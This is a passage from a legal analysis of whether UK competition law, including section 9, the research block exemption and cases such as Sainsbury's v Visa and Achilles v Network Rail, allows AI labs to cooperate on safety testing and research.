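A separate test protects competition to invent things that do not yet have a market. It applies to agreements made since 1 January 2024 and covers two kinds of research. One is work on a new product that would create its own market instead of replacing an existing product. The other is what the order calls an R&D cluster, meaning research towards an aim too broad or too early to describe as a specific product. Understanding how AI models work internally is plausibly such an aim.

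If the parties compete in research of this kind, there must be at least three comparable research efforts by outsiders, or three outsiders able to carry out such research independently. The parties can add the two groups together to reach three. Whether an existing effort is comparable depends on factors such as its size, stage and resources, and whether its results are likely to reach the UK. The CMA suggests that research six to eight years from market may not be comparable with research that is one year away. Press reports and published business plans can serve as evidence. An effort that one of the parties funds doesn't count, which could rule out a university group working on the same problem with a lab's money.

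The interpretability project would probably pass this test, since other AI developers and academic groups could do similar work. But the agreement may also have to stay within the 25% ceiling. If the research is a broad inquiry, the ceiling may not apply. The more directly the research feeds into the labs' next models, the more likely the ceiling is to apply and three leading labs are to exceed it.

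The testing pact is harder to exempt. The labs are testing models that will replace their existing ones, so the ceiling almost certainly applies. If the training method could also lead to an entirely new kind of product, the labs would need to find three outsiders able to develop that product. The promise is therefore easiest to exempt when enough other firms could pursue the dangerous method anyway, which is when the promise does least to prevent the danger.

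### Why a limit on independent research matters

An agreement loses the whole exemption if it contains a hardcore restriction, a term that the order treats as seriously harmful. The list includes price fixing and limits on output or sales, with exceptions for some joint production and distribution. It also includes certain limits on a party's freedom to do its own research or to work with others:

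- The parties may not restrict each other's research in an unconnected field at any time.
- They may not restrict research in the same field, or a connected one, after the joint work has ended.

A promise not to do separate research in the same field while the joint work continues is not automatically a hardcore restriction. The labs could study the training method together for a year and promise not to experiment with it alone during that year. But they could not promise to hold off until the method was safe if the joint study might end before then, and labs worried about a dangerous method would probably want that longer promise. They would also need to show that the method was connected to their joint research, since testing finished models is a different activity from inventing ways to train them.

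The restriction matters because firms innovate partly to overtake their rivals. The CMA calls this dynamic competition, and says it also pushes established firms to improve their existing products. If all three labs stop, customers lose the chance that a lab working alone would find a safe way to use the method, or learn something from it that leads to a better model.

The CMA is strict about such losses even when cooperation would speed up innovation. In one of its examples, two companies are each 18 months from launching a new electronic component, and nobody else could develop a substitute. They agree to drop one prototype and finish the other together in less than a year. The block exemption doesn't apply, and the CMA thinks the agreement is probably unlawful because the time saved is unlikely to make up for losing a competing product. The three labs couldn't claim to be bringing a product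 to market sooner. They would have to rely on the harm they had avoided, and the order contains no exception for safety.

The parties would have to rely on the section 9 exemption instead, but the CMA says an agreement with a hardcore restriction is unlikely to qualify. The Court of Appeal held, in a case about a different block exemption, that a hardcore restriction is not always a restriction by object. But the CMA won't treat an agreement with a hardcore restriction as too minor to matter, even if the parties' combined market share is below 10%.

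The order is more lenient about "excluded restrictions". One is a promise not to challenge another party's patents on the results after the agreement expires. Another is a promise not to license the results to outsiders, unless at least one party exploits the results in the UK. If a court can separate such a term from the rest of the agreement, only that term loses the exemption.

The table applies the conditions to both projects.

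| Condition | Interpretability project | Testing pact |
|---|---|---|
| Joint research | Passes | The tests pass; the promise may pass if the labs study the method together |
| Access to results | Passes if the agreement grants rights to use them | Passes only if all three labs can use the final results |
| Access to existing know-how | Passes if the agreement provides for it | Passes if the agreement provides for it, perhaps including private tests |
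| 25% ceiling | Likely to fail if the research improves existing models | Likely to fail |
| Three outside rivals, where required | Likely to pass | Depends on who else could develop the method |
| No hardcore restrictions | Passes | Fails if the promise outlasts the joint work or covers an unconnected field |
| No excluded restrictions | Passes | Passes unless the labs add one |

The labs could drop the promise from the pact, publish what they learned about the training method, and let each lab decide independently whether to use it. That would remove the hardcore restriction, but the tests might still fall outside the exemption if the labs' market share is above the ceiling.

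### How long the exemption lasts

If the parties use the results separately, the exemption lasts as long as the research does. Because they measure their market shares when they sign, a lab doesn't lose the exemption if it becomes much larger during the project. If they exploit the results jointly, the exemption continues for seven years after the first resulting product reaches the UK market. After that, it continues only while their combined share is 25% or less. If they later exceed 25%, they have a grace period of two calendar years.

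The CMA can demand information about an agreement, normally within ten working days, and can cancel the exemption if a party has no reasonable excuse for failing to provide it. It can also cancel the exemption if it decides that the agreement doesn't meet the section 9 conditions. Before cancelling, it must give notice and consider the parties' response, and the cancellation affects only the future. A breach of the order's main conditions removes the exemption without any decision by the CMA. A lab that misjudged its market share at the start could therefore learn years later that the exemption had never applied.

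The order expires at the end of 2035. The government must publish its first review by the end of 2027, which gives labs a chance to ask for conditions better suited to safety research.

### Specialisation and technology licences

Two other block exemptions might cover parts of a safety project. The specialisation exemption applies when competitors make something jointly, or when one stops making it and buys it from another. For example, a lab might stop making its own misuse filter and buy a rival's. The parties' combined share must not exceed 20%, and if they build the filter into their chatbots, the limit applies to the chatbot market too. For licences, the current law is the UK Government's *Competition Act 1998 (Technology Transfer Agreements Block Exemption) Order 2026*, which replaced rules inherited from the EU on 1 May 2026. It covers only agreements between two firms, so three labs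 could not use it for a single shared licence. Competitors must have no more than 20% of the market for the products made under the licence, and no more than 20% of the market for the technology unless at least three independent alternatives to it exist. The order treats limits on either competitor's research as hardcore unless they are indispensable to keep licensed know-how from leaking, so a promise to avoid a dangerous training method would also fail under this exemption.

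## Can a safety agreement meet the section 9 conditions?

An agreement that fits no block exemption can still be lawful if it meets the conditions of section 9 by itself. The CMA accepts that parties can rely on section 9 even when their agreement restricts competition by object. The section, in the part of the Act headed *Part I Competition*, has four conditions, and an agreement must meet them all:

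- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the resulting benefit.
- It places no restriction on the parties that is not "indispensable" to achieving those aims.
- It does not give the parties the chance to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

The labs must prove that their agreement meets the section 9 conditions, so a customer suing over a delayed model would not have to show that the delay was useless.

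### Do fewer accidents count as an improvement?

Section 9 does not mention safety, but the CMA counts gains in quality among the qualifying "efficiencies", and a model that less often leaks data or gives dangerous advice is a better product. Shared research that finds better ways to detect such faults also seems to qualify as technical progress. Preventing harm to people who never use the product fits the conditions less clearly, although avoiding a very large loss could reasonably count as economic progress.

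*AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) offers some support for the view that a safety agreement can meet the section 9 conditions. It examines fourteen forms of cooperation between AI companies, mainly under EU competition law. Hua and Belfield regard the EU exemption, on which Parliament modelled section 9, as a legitimate way to make cooperation lawful. They also argue that cooperation can help innovation, consumer trust, adoption and interoperability (the ability of different products to work together). These benefits fit section 9 well, because the people who use AI models would receive them directly.

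*Achilles Information Limited v Network Rail Infrastructure Limited* (2019), a railway case in the Competition Appeal Tribunal, is a useful guide to how a British court handles a safety argument. Network Rail, which owned most of Britain's main-line track, required firms that worked beside the track to pass checks run by a single scheme, RISQS, even if they were working for somebody else. Achilles, which wanted to sell a competing checking service, sued. Network Rail argued that having one scheme protected workers and passengers.

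Achilles agreed that the checks helped to reduce accidents. It disputed only the exclusivity, and it won. The Tribunal held that the benefits must come from the restriction itself, and found that the safety benefits came from good checking, which more than one company could provide. The Tribunal added that it would have considered whether exclusivity was indispensable if exclusivity had made the railway safer. That suggests safety can count as a benefit in principle.

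A lab would have to separate the restriction from the rest of its own agreement in the same way. If several labs promise to delay their models while they test them together, the tests find the faults and the delay is the restriction. The delay helps to find faults if the tests need a finished model and take longer than the labs would otherwise wait, but not if the labs could finish the same tests before the planned release date.

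The CMA also expects more benefits from agreements that combine different skills or assets. Joint testing does this when each lab contributes its own tests and specialists, but an agreement only to delay releases does not. Benefits that only the parties receive don't count, so labs could not rely on the money they would save on lawsuits after accidents.

### What evidence would the labs need?

The leading judgment is the UK Supreme Court's *Sainsbury's Supermarkets Ltd v Visa Europe Services LLC and others* (2020), which decided claims by several retailers against Visa and Mastercard. Whenever a shopper paid by card, the retailer's bank paid a fee to the shopper's bank and passed the cost on to the retailer. The card schemes' rules set a default fee, which for most of the period made up about 90% of what retailers paid to accept cards. The court held that the default fee restricted competition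 because it set a minimum charge that no retailer could negotiate away.

Visa and Mastercard wanted to show that the fee's benefits justified it, and complained that the Court of Appeal had demanded more than the usual civil standard of proof, which is that a fact is more likely than not (the "balance of probabilities"). The Supreme Court thought the real dispute was about the type of evidence. The ordinary standard applies, but a party claiming the exemption needs cogent empirical evidence to weigh the benefits against the harm. According to slides published by the Competition Law Association, the Court of Appeal's view was that economic theory is insufficient.

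The card schemes had relied on the merchant indifference test, an economic method for estimating the fee at which a retailer would be equally happy to take a card or cash. According to *Case Comment* (Bridge, Henderson and colleagues, 2020), the court agreed with the European Commission that the test was no "silver bullet" and that the schemes still had to support it with evidence.

AI labs would find this harder than the card schemes did. Banks have records of billions of card payments, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate their frequency. A survey of experts, or a mathematical model of a race between labs, would have much the same weakness as the merchant indifference test. A record of earlier joint tests would be more persuasive, because it could show how many serious faults a rival's testers found that the developer had missed, and what damage similar faults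 did when they reached customers. The labs might be able to use it to prove a reduction in fraud or data leaks, but it would be much weaker evidence about the rare disasters that worry them most.

The labs could argue that they need only prove, on the balance of probabilities, that their agreement lowers the risk of a disaster by enough to outweigh any harm it does. This seems the better view, and they would not have to prove that a disaster was more likely than not. But the CMA says the parties must show that the agreement is "likely" to produce objective efficiencies, and an opponent would argue that tests with a one-in-a-hundred chance of preventing a disaster are unlikely to produce any efficiencies.

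The railway judgment shows how closely judges examine predictions about safety. Network Rail's witnesses had imagined the confusion that 15 to 20 competing schemes might cause. The Tribunal thought Achilles would probably be the only new one and refused to judge the rule by an unrealistic scenario. It also found general statements about complexity and risk of little help, because it wanted to know the specific, practical consequences of allowing a second scheme. Labs that justified a delay by describing the worst an AI system could do would invite the same response. They would do better to name the fault, explain how it could cause harm and show how the tests would catch it.

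Sincerity would help AI labs only a little. Network Rail made no money from its rule, and its safety managers clearly believed in it, so the Tribunal said it did not disagree with them lightly, but it still disagreed. Labs that delay their rivals' products have a commercial interest in the result, so they could expect less trust.

A letter of May 2018 also weakened Network Rail's safety argument, although the Tribunal did not think the company had invented the argument for the trial. In the letter, a senior manager defended the rule by citing efficiency and did not mention safety. A lab should therefore record its safety reasons when it signs an agreement. Any internal message in which staff welcome the extra time to catch up with a rival would damage its case.

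The Tribunal also checked Network Rail's estimate that accepting one more scheme would cost it at least £456,888 in the first year. After removing costs that Network Rail would not have to bear, the Tribunal put the extra staffing cost at no more than £65,000 to £85,000 and expected technology to add little. The market that Achilles wanted to enter was worth only about £1.8 million, yet the Tribunal thought the benefits of competition would outweigh the extra cost.

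### Whose benefits count?

According to the CMA, consumers receive a fair share if the benefits at least compensate them for the harm the agreement causes. Visa argued that a court should add up the effects on everyone who used its cards. Retailers paid more because of the fee, but shoppers could get rewards from their banks, such as cashback and air miles.

The Supreme Court rejected this argument. The agreement restricted competition in the market for services to retailers, so the benefits had to compensate retailers. Gains to shoppers, who were customers in a different market, could not make up for any shortfall. The court relied on Advocate General Mengozzi's opinion in an earlier Mastercard case before the EU's Court of Justice. According to Bridge and colleagues, he reasoned that competition law does not exist to let firms harm consumers in one market for the benefit of consumers in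 another.

This is a serious obstacle for safety agreements, because much of the harm they aim to prevent would fall on people outside the market. Subscribers who wait longer for a better model are in the position of the retailers. A hospital patient whose records an AI agent might otherwise steal is in the position of the shoppers, or a weaker one, since the shoppers belonged to the same payment system as the retailers. If the patient does not use the labs' models, the patient's gain, however large, cannot compensate subscribers for the delay.

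The same reasoning would apply to the Windfall Clause, a proposal Hua and Belfield examine, under which AI companies would share out exceptionally large profits. If such an agreement restricted competition, gifts to the world's poor would not compensate the companies' customers.

The labs might try to widen the group of people whose benefits count. The Court of Appeal allowed benefits in another market to count if the consumers in both markets were substantially the same. But the Supreme Court reached the same result by different reasoning, so it would be risky to rely on that exception.

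Indirect use is more promising. Brick Court Chambers, a set of barristers, reads the judgment as covering both direct and indirect consumers of the restricted product, and the CMA defines consumers the same way. If a bank runs its customer service on a lab's model, the bank is a user and its customers are arguably indirect users. As more businesses build AI into their services, indirect users come closer to being the whole population. The labs would still have to count any losses the delay caused them.

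The CMA takes a more generous view of benefits to the public in its guidance on climate agreements, but it has not extended that approach to AI safety.

How to measure the harm is also unsettled. Retailers may recover some of the card fee by raising their own prices, and it is unclear whether a court should consider this when applying the fair share condition. In the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *The Umbrella Interchange Fee Claimants v The Umbrella Interchange Fee Defendants* (2026), the chair left that legal question to a ten-week trial on exemption, due to start in October 2027. He postponed any evidence about individual retailers to a later trial and suggested that it might never be needed. The answer could matter to labs with many business customers, because those customers might also raise their prices to recover the cost of a delay.

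### A four-week delay in figures

An invented example shows how much the choice of beneficiaries matters. Several labs agree to hold back each new model for four weeks while they test it together. The delay costs each of their ten million UK subscribers £3 in lost value, or £30 million in all. The tests cut the chance of an accident that would cost the UK £5 billion from 2% to 1%.

The expected gain is one percentage point of £5 billion, or £50 million. Subscribers receive £20 million of it, and everyone else in the country receives the remaining £30 million.

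Under the Supreme Court's approach, a court can count only the £20 million that reaches subscribers, which is £10 million less than they lose. The agreement therefore fails the fair share condition, even though it leaves the country as a whole £20 million better off. It would pass if the court could count everybody's gains.

The assumption that subscribers receive 40% of the gain is generous. If the accident harmed everyone equally, ten million subscribers in a country of roughly 70 million people would receive about £7 million.

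The agreement might pass if indirect users are counted. Suppose another 40 million people use the models through banks, shops and employers. The delay costs them 25p each, or £10 million in total, and they receive £25 million of the gain. Users as a whole would lose £40 million and gain £45 million. The agreement would then pass if the court accepted all these people as consumers of the same product and let their gains offset the subscribers' losses.

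The probabilities matter as much as the choice of beneficiaries. The table varies only the risk, keeping the cost at £30 million, the harm from an accident at £5 billion and the subscribers' share at 40%.

| Chance of the accident without and with tests | Expected gain to the UK | Subscribers' part | If only subscribers count | If everyone counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% to 0.1% | £5m | £2m | Fails | Fails |
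| 2% to 1.5% | £25m | £10m | Fails | Fails |
| 2% to 1% | £50m | £20m | Fails | Passes |
| 2% to 0.5% | £75m | £30m | Just passes | Passes |
| 4% to 2% | £100m | £40m | Passes | Passes |

The tests must cut the risk of the accident by at least 1.5 percentage points if only benefits to subscribers count, or by at least 0.6 points if benefits to everyone count. If the risk was below 1.5% to begin with, even tests that eliminated it could not compensate subscribers.

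Three of the rows describe tests that halve the risk. Two experts could agree that the tests halve the risk and still disagree about whether the safety agreement was lawful, because one put the original risk at 0.2% and the other at 4%. Estimates of risk from advanced AI differ by more than that, and there is little data to choose between them. The labs have the burden of proof, so they lose if the judges can't decide.

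The size of the accident is equally open to dispute. If it would cost £7.5 billion, the original one-point reduction would be worth £30 million to subscribers and the agreement would just pass. The labs could also argue that people will pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster, as they do when they buy insurance. Evidence of what subscribers would pay for a safer model might support that argument better than another estimate of the probability.

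The gain must also come from the delay. If the labs could run half of the useful tests without postponing anything, the delay would produce only £25 million of the £50 million. The agreement would then fail even if everyone's benefits counted.

### Could each lab act alone?

A restriction is indispensable only if there is no economically practicable and less restrictive way to achieve the same benefit. The obvious alternative is for each lab to decide for itself how long to test its models.

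The first argument against relying on that alternative concerns competition. Hua and Belfield describe a widespread concern that AI research could become a race for technological superiority, and they think companies probably need to cooperate to develop AI responsibly. A lab that waited four weeks alone might lose customers to a rival that did not wait. Those customers would then be using the less thoroughly tested model, so the delay would have protected hardly anyone.

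But the same authors also call responsible development an essential part of how AI companies compete, because a company that falls short can suffer severe commercial harm. Their example is the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that misused Facebook users' data. If customers punish unsafe companies, a lab could win business by running longer tests on its own and advertising them. Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals partly supports this argument.

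Which of these accounts is right depends on the market, and the labs would need evidence for theirs. Sales figures might show that customers left after an earlier delay, or internal documents might show that a lab cut its tests short because a rival was about to launch. Without such evidence, a court could well conclude that each lab could have tested for longer but chose not to.

It would also consider arrangements short of a joint delay. In the railway case, the Competition Appeal Tribunal thought Network Rail could protect safety by setting a clear standard, monitoring the checking companies and requiring them to share data in a common format. Labs could similarly agree on a test method, publish the results and each choose their own release date. To justify a joint delay, they would have to explain why this would not work, for example because labs had previously released models despite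 bad results.

Another alternative is to leave safety standards to a regulator. Achilles cited an EU judgment about Hilti, a nail gun maker, for the view that public authorities rather than dominant companies have the main responsibility for setting and enforcing safety standards. Labs would have a better answer to this if no authority had set a standard for the danger.

Even if some delay is indispensable, a four-week delay may not be. According to One Essex Court's *Court of Appeal allows Sainsbury's appeal*, the card schemes had to prove that the particular fee level they defended was necessary for its benefits. By the same logic, labs would have to justify the length of their delay.

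In the invented example, this could decide the case. Suppose two weeks of testing would achieve 90% of the reduction in risk and cost subscribers half as much. They would lose £15 million and gain £18 million, so the shorter delay would give them a fair share even without counting benefits to anyone else. The other two weeks would cost them another £15 million and bring them only £2 million. A lab could probably defend an agreement to delay for two weeks, but not one to delay for four.

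The labs would need to justify every other restriction in the same way. For example, a ban on announcing a model during testing might not protect anyone.

### Would enough competition remain?

An agreement fails the last condition if it lets the parties eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products, no matter how much safer it makes those products.

A four-week delay would probably meet this condition. The labs would still compete on prices, features and the models they had already released, and each would continue to decide what to build next. It would be harder to tell whether a much longer pause met the condition.

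A court might look at only part of the AI market. Network Rail argued that Achilles could find other customers in the rail industry. The Tribunal looked instead at the firms that needed access to Network Rail's own track, and said it would have found that the rule allowed Network Rail to eliminate competition for their business. A court could similarly treat the most capable models as a substantial part of the market, especially if businesses could not do the same work with older ones.

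OpenAI's Assist Clause is closer to the limit of what section 9 allows. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Hua and Belfield acknowledge that such a commitment could require a company to effectively shut down or fundamentally change its business, but they think the extreme risks of advanced AI can justify the sacrifice. Under section 9, a company could cite those risks to help prove a benefit, but they could not excuse the loss of competition if the two companies had been the only serious rivals.

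Strong competitors outside the agreement make this condition easier to meet, but they can also reduce the benefit. Suppose outsiders account for half of the 2% risk in the example. Tests that halve the risk from the participating labs would then cut the total risk only to 1.5%, and the expected gain would fall to £25 million, less than the £30 million cost. Bringing the outsiders into the agreement would restore the £50 million gain but leave fewer independent rivals.

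## How far has UK law moved from EU law since Brexit?

The section 9 conditions come from Article 101(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, and the Chapter I prohibition is modelled on Article 101(1), the EU's ban on restrictive agreements. British courts therefore spent two decades reading the Act alongside EU judgments. They no longer have to follow new EU judgments, but most of the older case law still applies. So far the two systems differ more in which agreements they exempt automatically and how far back a damages claim can go than in what they prohibit.

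### The wording of the two exemptions

Article 101(3) contains the same four conditions as section 9, in almost the same words. Article 101(3) refers to improving the production or distribution "of goods", while section 9 omits "of goods". This makes no difference to a chatbot subscription, because the European Commission also applies Article 101(3) to services.

Under the treaty, the ban "may" be "declared inapplicable", whereas under section 9 an agreement "is exempt". The treaty's wording dates from the period before 2004, when firms needed a decision from the Commission. The EU also makes firms prove that they qualify, though that rule is in a regulation rather than the treaty.

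The wording is therefore no reason to expect a different result. But each provision protects competition in its own territory, so the CMA would consider what a safety agreement does for users in the UK, and the Commission what it does for users in the EU.

### From section 60 to section 60A

Before Brexit, section 60 of the Act required UK courts and authorities to decide cases consistently with EU law "so far as is possible". If the EU's Court of Justice changed its interpretation of the law, UK courts normally had to follow.

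*The Competition (Amendment etc.) (EU Exit) Regulations 2019* replaced this duty with section 60A, which took effect when the Brexit transition period ended on 31 December 2020. Courts, tribunals and the CMA must still avoid inconsistency with the EU court's principles and decisions from before that date. They must also "have regard to" Commission decisions and statements from before then, unless the Commission has since withdrawn them. This second duty is weaker, but it is why an old Commission notice still helps to decide whether a restriction is appreciable.

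The duty gives way to binding UK precedent, such as the Supreme Court's ruling in *Sainsbury's* that benefits must reach consumers in the restricted market. If the EU court later took a more generous view, the Competition Appeal Tribunal would still have to follow the Supreme Court.

A court or the CMA may also depart from the older EU case law if it thinks this appropriate in the light of any of the following:

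- differences between the UK and EU provisions
- differences between UK and EU markets
- developments in forms of economic activity since the EU ruling
- generally accepted principles of competition analysis
- a later ruling by the EU court
- the particular circumstances of the case

These grounds are broad, and the last could cover almost anything. Section 60A lets the CMA and the Tribunal rely on them as well as the courts, whereas in most fields only senior courts can depart from EU case law of this age.

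A lab might try to use the third ground. In 2008 the EU court ruled, in a case about Irish beef processors, that a good aim does not excuse a harmful agreement. The lab could argue that nobody then had in mind an industry whose products might escape human control. That argument is possible but not strong, because the ruling did not depend on anything specific to the beef industry. UK courts have also adopted the same approach in their own judgments, and section 60A does not allow lower courts to depart from those.

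### The 2023 Act changed mostly labels

The Retained EU Law (Revocation and Reform) Act 2023 changed little in competition law. EU law that the UK had kept after Brexit became "assimilated law" on 1 January 2024, and section 10 of the *Competition Act 1998*, which keeps certain EU block exemptions in force, was updated to use the new term. The grounds in section 60A did not change.

The 2023 Act also ended the supremacy of EU law and removed the EU's "general principles", such as proportionality, from UK law. This could affect marginal cases, because section 60A does not require consistency with a principle that UK law has excluded. But the tests for object, effect and exemption are interpretations of the competition rules themselves, so they probably survive. Another part of the Act would have given courts new tests for departing from EU case law generally, but ministers cancelled its planned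 October 2024 start.

### Separate block exemptions

Block exemptions have changed more. Before Brexit, an agreement that met the terms of an EU block exemption was also automatically exempt in the UK. The Competition Law Association's *United Kingdom National Report* (2019) calls this "parallel exemption". The UK had adopted only one block exemption of its own.

At the end of the transition period, the UK kept seven EU block exemption regulations in domestic law. It has since replaced most of them with its own orders as they expired. In April 2024, section 10 of the Competition Act 1998 still listed the EU's 2010 research regulation, which had expired at the end of 2022. A lab cannot rely on that entry, because an exemption under section 10 ends when the underlying regulation expires.

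The UK's research block exemption, which replaced the retained EU version, is stricter in one respect than the EU regulation in force since July 2023. The UK test requires at least three outside rivals able to match a joint project, and the EU regulation has no equivalent. The Commission proposed a similar test in 2022 but dropped it from the final version, keeping a power to withdraw the exemption in individual cases. If only two outsiders could match a joint project on AI interpretability, the project might be exempt under EU law but not under UK law.

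### Guidance and decided cases

The CMA's and the Commission's guidance has also begun to differ. Each revised its guidance on horizontal agreements in 2023, and neither has to follow the other's. They differ most clearly on whose benefits count. The Commission accepts benefits to wider society if the people who gain overlap substantially with the consumers in the affected market, while the CMA is more generous towards climate agreements. However, the guidance does not bind courts, and a judge hearing a damages claim would start with *Sainsbury's*.

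UK and EU case law differ most clearly on time limits. The EU court ruled in *Volvo* (2022) and *Heureka* (2024) that the time limit for a damages claim cannot start until the infringement has ended. Retailers suing Visa and Mastercard wanted the same rule in England so that they could recover older losses. In *Umbrella Interchange Fee Claimants v Umbrella Interchange Fee Defendants* (2024), they argued before the Court of Appeal that *Volvo* had only recognised a rule that existed in EU law before Brexit. The court rejected their appeal. A customer of an AI lab might therefore be able to claim for an older loss in Germany but not in England.

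| Difference | Where it lies | Practical effect so far |
|---|---|---|
| Section 9 and Article 101(3) | Text | None of substance |
| No automatic UK exemption under EU block exemptions | Text | Firms must check two sets of rules |
| Three outside rivals for research into new products | Text | Can remove the UK exemption alone |
| Wider benefits of climate agreements | Guidance | Affects what the CMA is likely to pursue, but binds no court |
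| Start of the time limit for damages | Decided cases | Retailers lost the chance to recover older losses |

The law firm DLA Piper's April 2026 note *UK-EU Competition Cooperation Agreement* describes the substantive approaches of the UK and EU as still largely similar. That seems right for most of what labs might do. For example, a private exchange of release dates would be as legally risky in the UK as in the EU.

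### Public aims and the *Wouters* principle

One older EU doctrine could help labs more than section 9 does, because it takes some rules outside the ban. In *Wouters* (2002), a Dutch bar association had forbidden lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants. The EU court accepted that the rule limited the services on offer. It still found no infringement, because the association could reasonably consider the rule necessary for the proper practice of law, which includes independence and strict professional secrecy.

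Under *Wouters*, a court considers a rule's context and aims, then asks whether its restrictive effects are inherent in pursuing those aims and go no further than necessary. In *Meca-Medina* (2006), the EU court applied the same reasoning to anti-doping rules in swimming.

This approach appeals to labs because nobody has to show that consumers in the restricted market receive a fair share of the benefits. The gain to a hospital patient whose records an AI agent might steal could count as part of the public aim, though a court would probably ignore it under section 9.

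*Wouters* was decided before the end of 2020, so section 60A requires UK courts to act consistently with it unless an exception applies. AI labs would still struggle to rely on it. The leading cases concern bodies that regulate a profession or a sport, often with some recognised public role, whereas a forum of AI companies that wrote rules for its own members would look more like a trade association. The forum would have a stronger case if a law gave it the task of setting safety standards and the government kept the final say.

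The safety argument would also need evidence. In *API* (2014), the EU court considered Italian minimum charges for road haulage, set by a body made up mainly of industry representatives. Italy defended the charges as protecting road safety. The court found that the Italian rules referred to safety only in general terms and established no link between safety and the charges. Limits on working hours and compulsory rest periods would have protected drivers more directly. That judgment also predates the end of 2020, and it resembles the Competition Appeal Tribunal's treatment of Network Rail. Labs that restricted output in the name of safety would have to explain why direct safety rules would not be enough.

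### What *Superleague* changed

In December 2023 the EU court narrowed the *Wouters* doctrine in *European Superleague Company*. The case concerned rules that let FIFA and UEFA, football's world and European governing bodies, refuse permission for a rival competition and punish the clubs and players who took part. The court held that the doctrine does not apply to agreements that restrict competition by object. Firms that make such an agreement can escape the ban only by meeting the conditions of Article 101(3).

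The ruling does not bind UK courts. Section 60A requires them to read the older principles as they stood at the end of 2020 and to disregard the effect of later EU decisions. Labs could therefore argue that *Wouters* is still available in the UK even for a restriction by object, because no earlier judgment had ruled this out so plainly.

Their opponents could argue that *Superleague* only spelled out what the older cases implied. The retailers' similar argument about *Volvo* shows that relying on a later judgment for this is difficult, but a UK judge could read the older cases alone and reach the same view. The opponents could also point to section 60A, which expressly allows a court to depart from an older principle in light of a later EU ruling, so a judge who finds *Superleague* persuasive is free to follow it.

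A UK court would probably follow it, at least for an agreement between commercial rivals. If a public aim could take even a restriction by object outside the ban, firms could avoid the section 9 conditions in the cases where those conditions matter most. A careful lawyer would treat *Wouters* as a fallback defence.

After *Superleague*, the doctrine can still apply in both UK and EU law to agreements that restrict competition only by effect. A certification rule that excludes some models but serves a real safety need is more likely to qualify than a promise to limit output.

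### A global agreement needs to be lawful twice

Section 9 exempts agreements only from the Chapter I prohibition. Article 101 can still apply to an agreement made anywhere in the world if the parties implement it in the EU or it has substantial effects there. Labs sell the same models in the UK and the EU, usually on the same release schedule, so most safety agreements between them would have to comply with both laws.

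Before Brexit, UK law could not prohibit an agreement that EU law allowed if the agreement affected trade between member states. That protection no longer applies. The Commission and the CMA can now investigate the same agreement in parallel, and each can impose its own fine.

Official support for an agreement in one jurisdiction does not protect it in the other. A British minister's order excluding an agreement from Chapter I would not bind the Commission, and a duty under EU law would be no defence in the UK. The Commission sometimes gives firms informal guidance letters on novel questions, but the CMA would be free to disagree with them.

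In the earlier example of a four-week delay, the labs would need evidence that the delay compensated users in the EU as well as users in the UK. If the agreement passed only one jurisdiction's test, they could limit it to that territory. But the delay was meant to keep a dangerous model from being released anywhere, so labs would do better to design the agreement around the stricter rule on each point.

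### The UK-EU cooperation agreement of February 2026

The UK and the EU took a step towards coordinating their investigations on 25 February 2026, when they signed an agreement in Brussels on cooperation in competition cases. The text is in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2026). The agreement covers the CMA, the Commission and the national competition authorities of all 27 member states. On the UK side it applies to the Competition Act, merger control, market investigations, the cartel offence and the disqualification of directors. It leaves out sector regulators such as Ofcom, as DLA Piper notes, and both sides' special regimes for digital markets.

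An authority must notify the others when its work is likely to affect the other side's important interests, but only after it has publicly announced a step in the case. Authorities investigating the same conduct may coordinate and must consider each other's interests. The agreement does not oblige them to reach the same result, and White & Case's *Bridging the Channel* points out that it does not harmonise the substantive law.

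The provisions on information matter most to a lab under investigation:

- Authorities may share information if their own law allows it, but no authority has to.
- They must consider asking the firm for consent if another authority requests this, unless domestic law lets them share without it.
- The recipient may use the information only to enforce competition law, and may use it in evidence only on the subject for which the first authority obtained it.
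- It needs written approval to pass the information to another domestic body or to a competition authority elsewhere, such as the US Department of Justice.

The CMA could not, for example, give the AI Security Institute a lab's test results supplied by the Commission without the Commission's approval. The agreement also bars the use of shared evidence to imprison anyone if the law of the authority that supplied it has no similar penalties for individuals.

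According to VBB's *EU-UK Competition Cooperation Agreement signed* (2026), a 2024 change to the Enterprise Act appears to let the CMA share a firm's confidential information without its consent, though some European authorities may have less freedom to do the same. A lab should therefore assume that documents it gives to the CMA could reach the European Commission.

It is unclear whether the agreement is in force. The government laid it before the UK Parliament on 15 April 2026, and the last step in that Parliament's record is dated 10 June. On the EU side, the Council needed the European Parliament's consent to conclude it. The EU published the text in its Official Journal on 19 October, according to InfoEUROPA's *Acuerdo entre la Unión Europea y Gran Bretaña normas de competencia* (2026). The agreement enters into force on the first day of the second month after the month in which the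 second side confirms that it has finished its procedures, not on publication. A final confirmation in October would have meant 1 December 2026, and one in November would mean 1 January 2027.

The authorities can act together without the agreement. On 1 April 2025 the CMA and the Commission both fined car manufacturers that had agreed not to compete in advertising how recyclable their vehicles were.

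## Could the CMA issue guidance like its green agreements guidance?

The CMA published its Green Agreements Guidance on 12 October 2023, eighteen months before it fined the car manufacturers. The guidance explains how competitors can cooperate lawfully on the environment, and it is the closest British precedent for what AI labs might want. The CMA wrote it without any change to the Competition Act, so it could in principle write an equivalent for AI safety, though the most generous part of the guidance would be the hardest to copy.

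The guidance grew out of advice that the CMA gave the government in March 2022. While preparing that advice, the CMA found that businesses wanted more clarity about what they could legally do together.

### What the guidance covers

Environmental sustainability agreements are agreements between competitors to reduce the environmental harm from economic activity. Climate change agreements, which aim to cut greenhouse gas emissions, are a subset that the CMA treats more favourably. Some agreements have both climate and other environmental benefits. The CMA calls these mixed agreements and applies the favourable treatment only to the climate benefits, as the law firm HSF Kramer explains. The guidance does not cover agreements with wider social aims, such as better working conditions, and it would not cover an AI safety agreement either.

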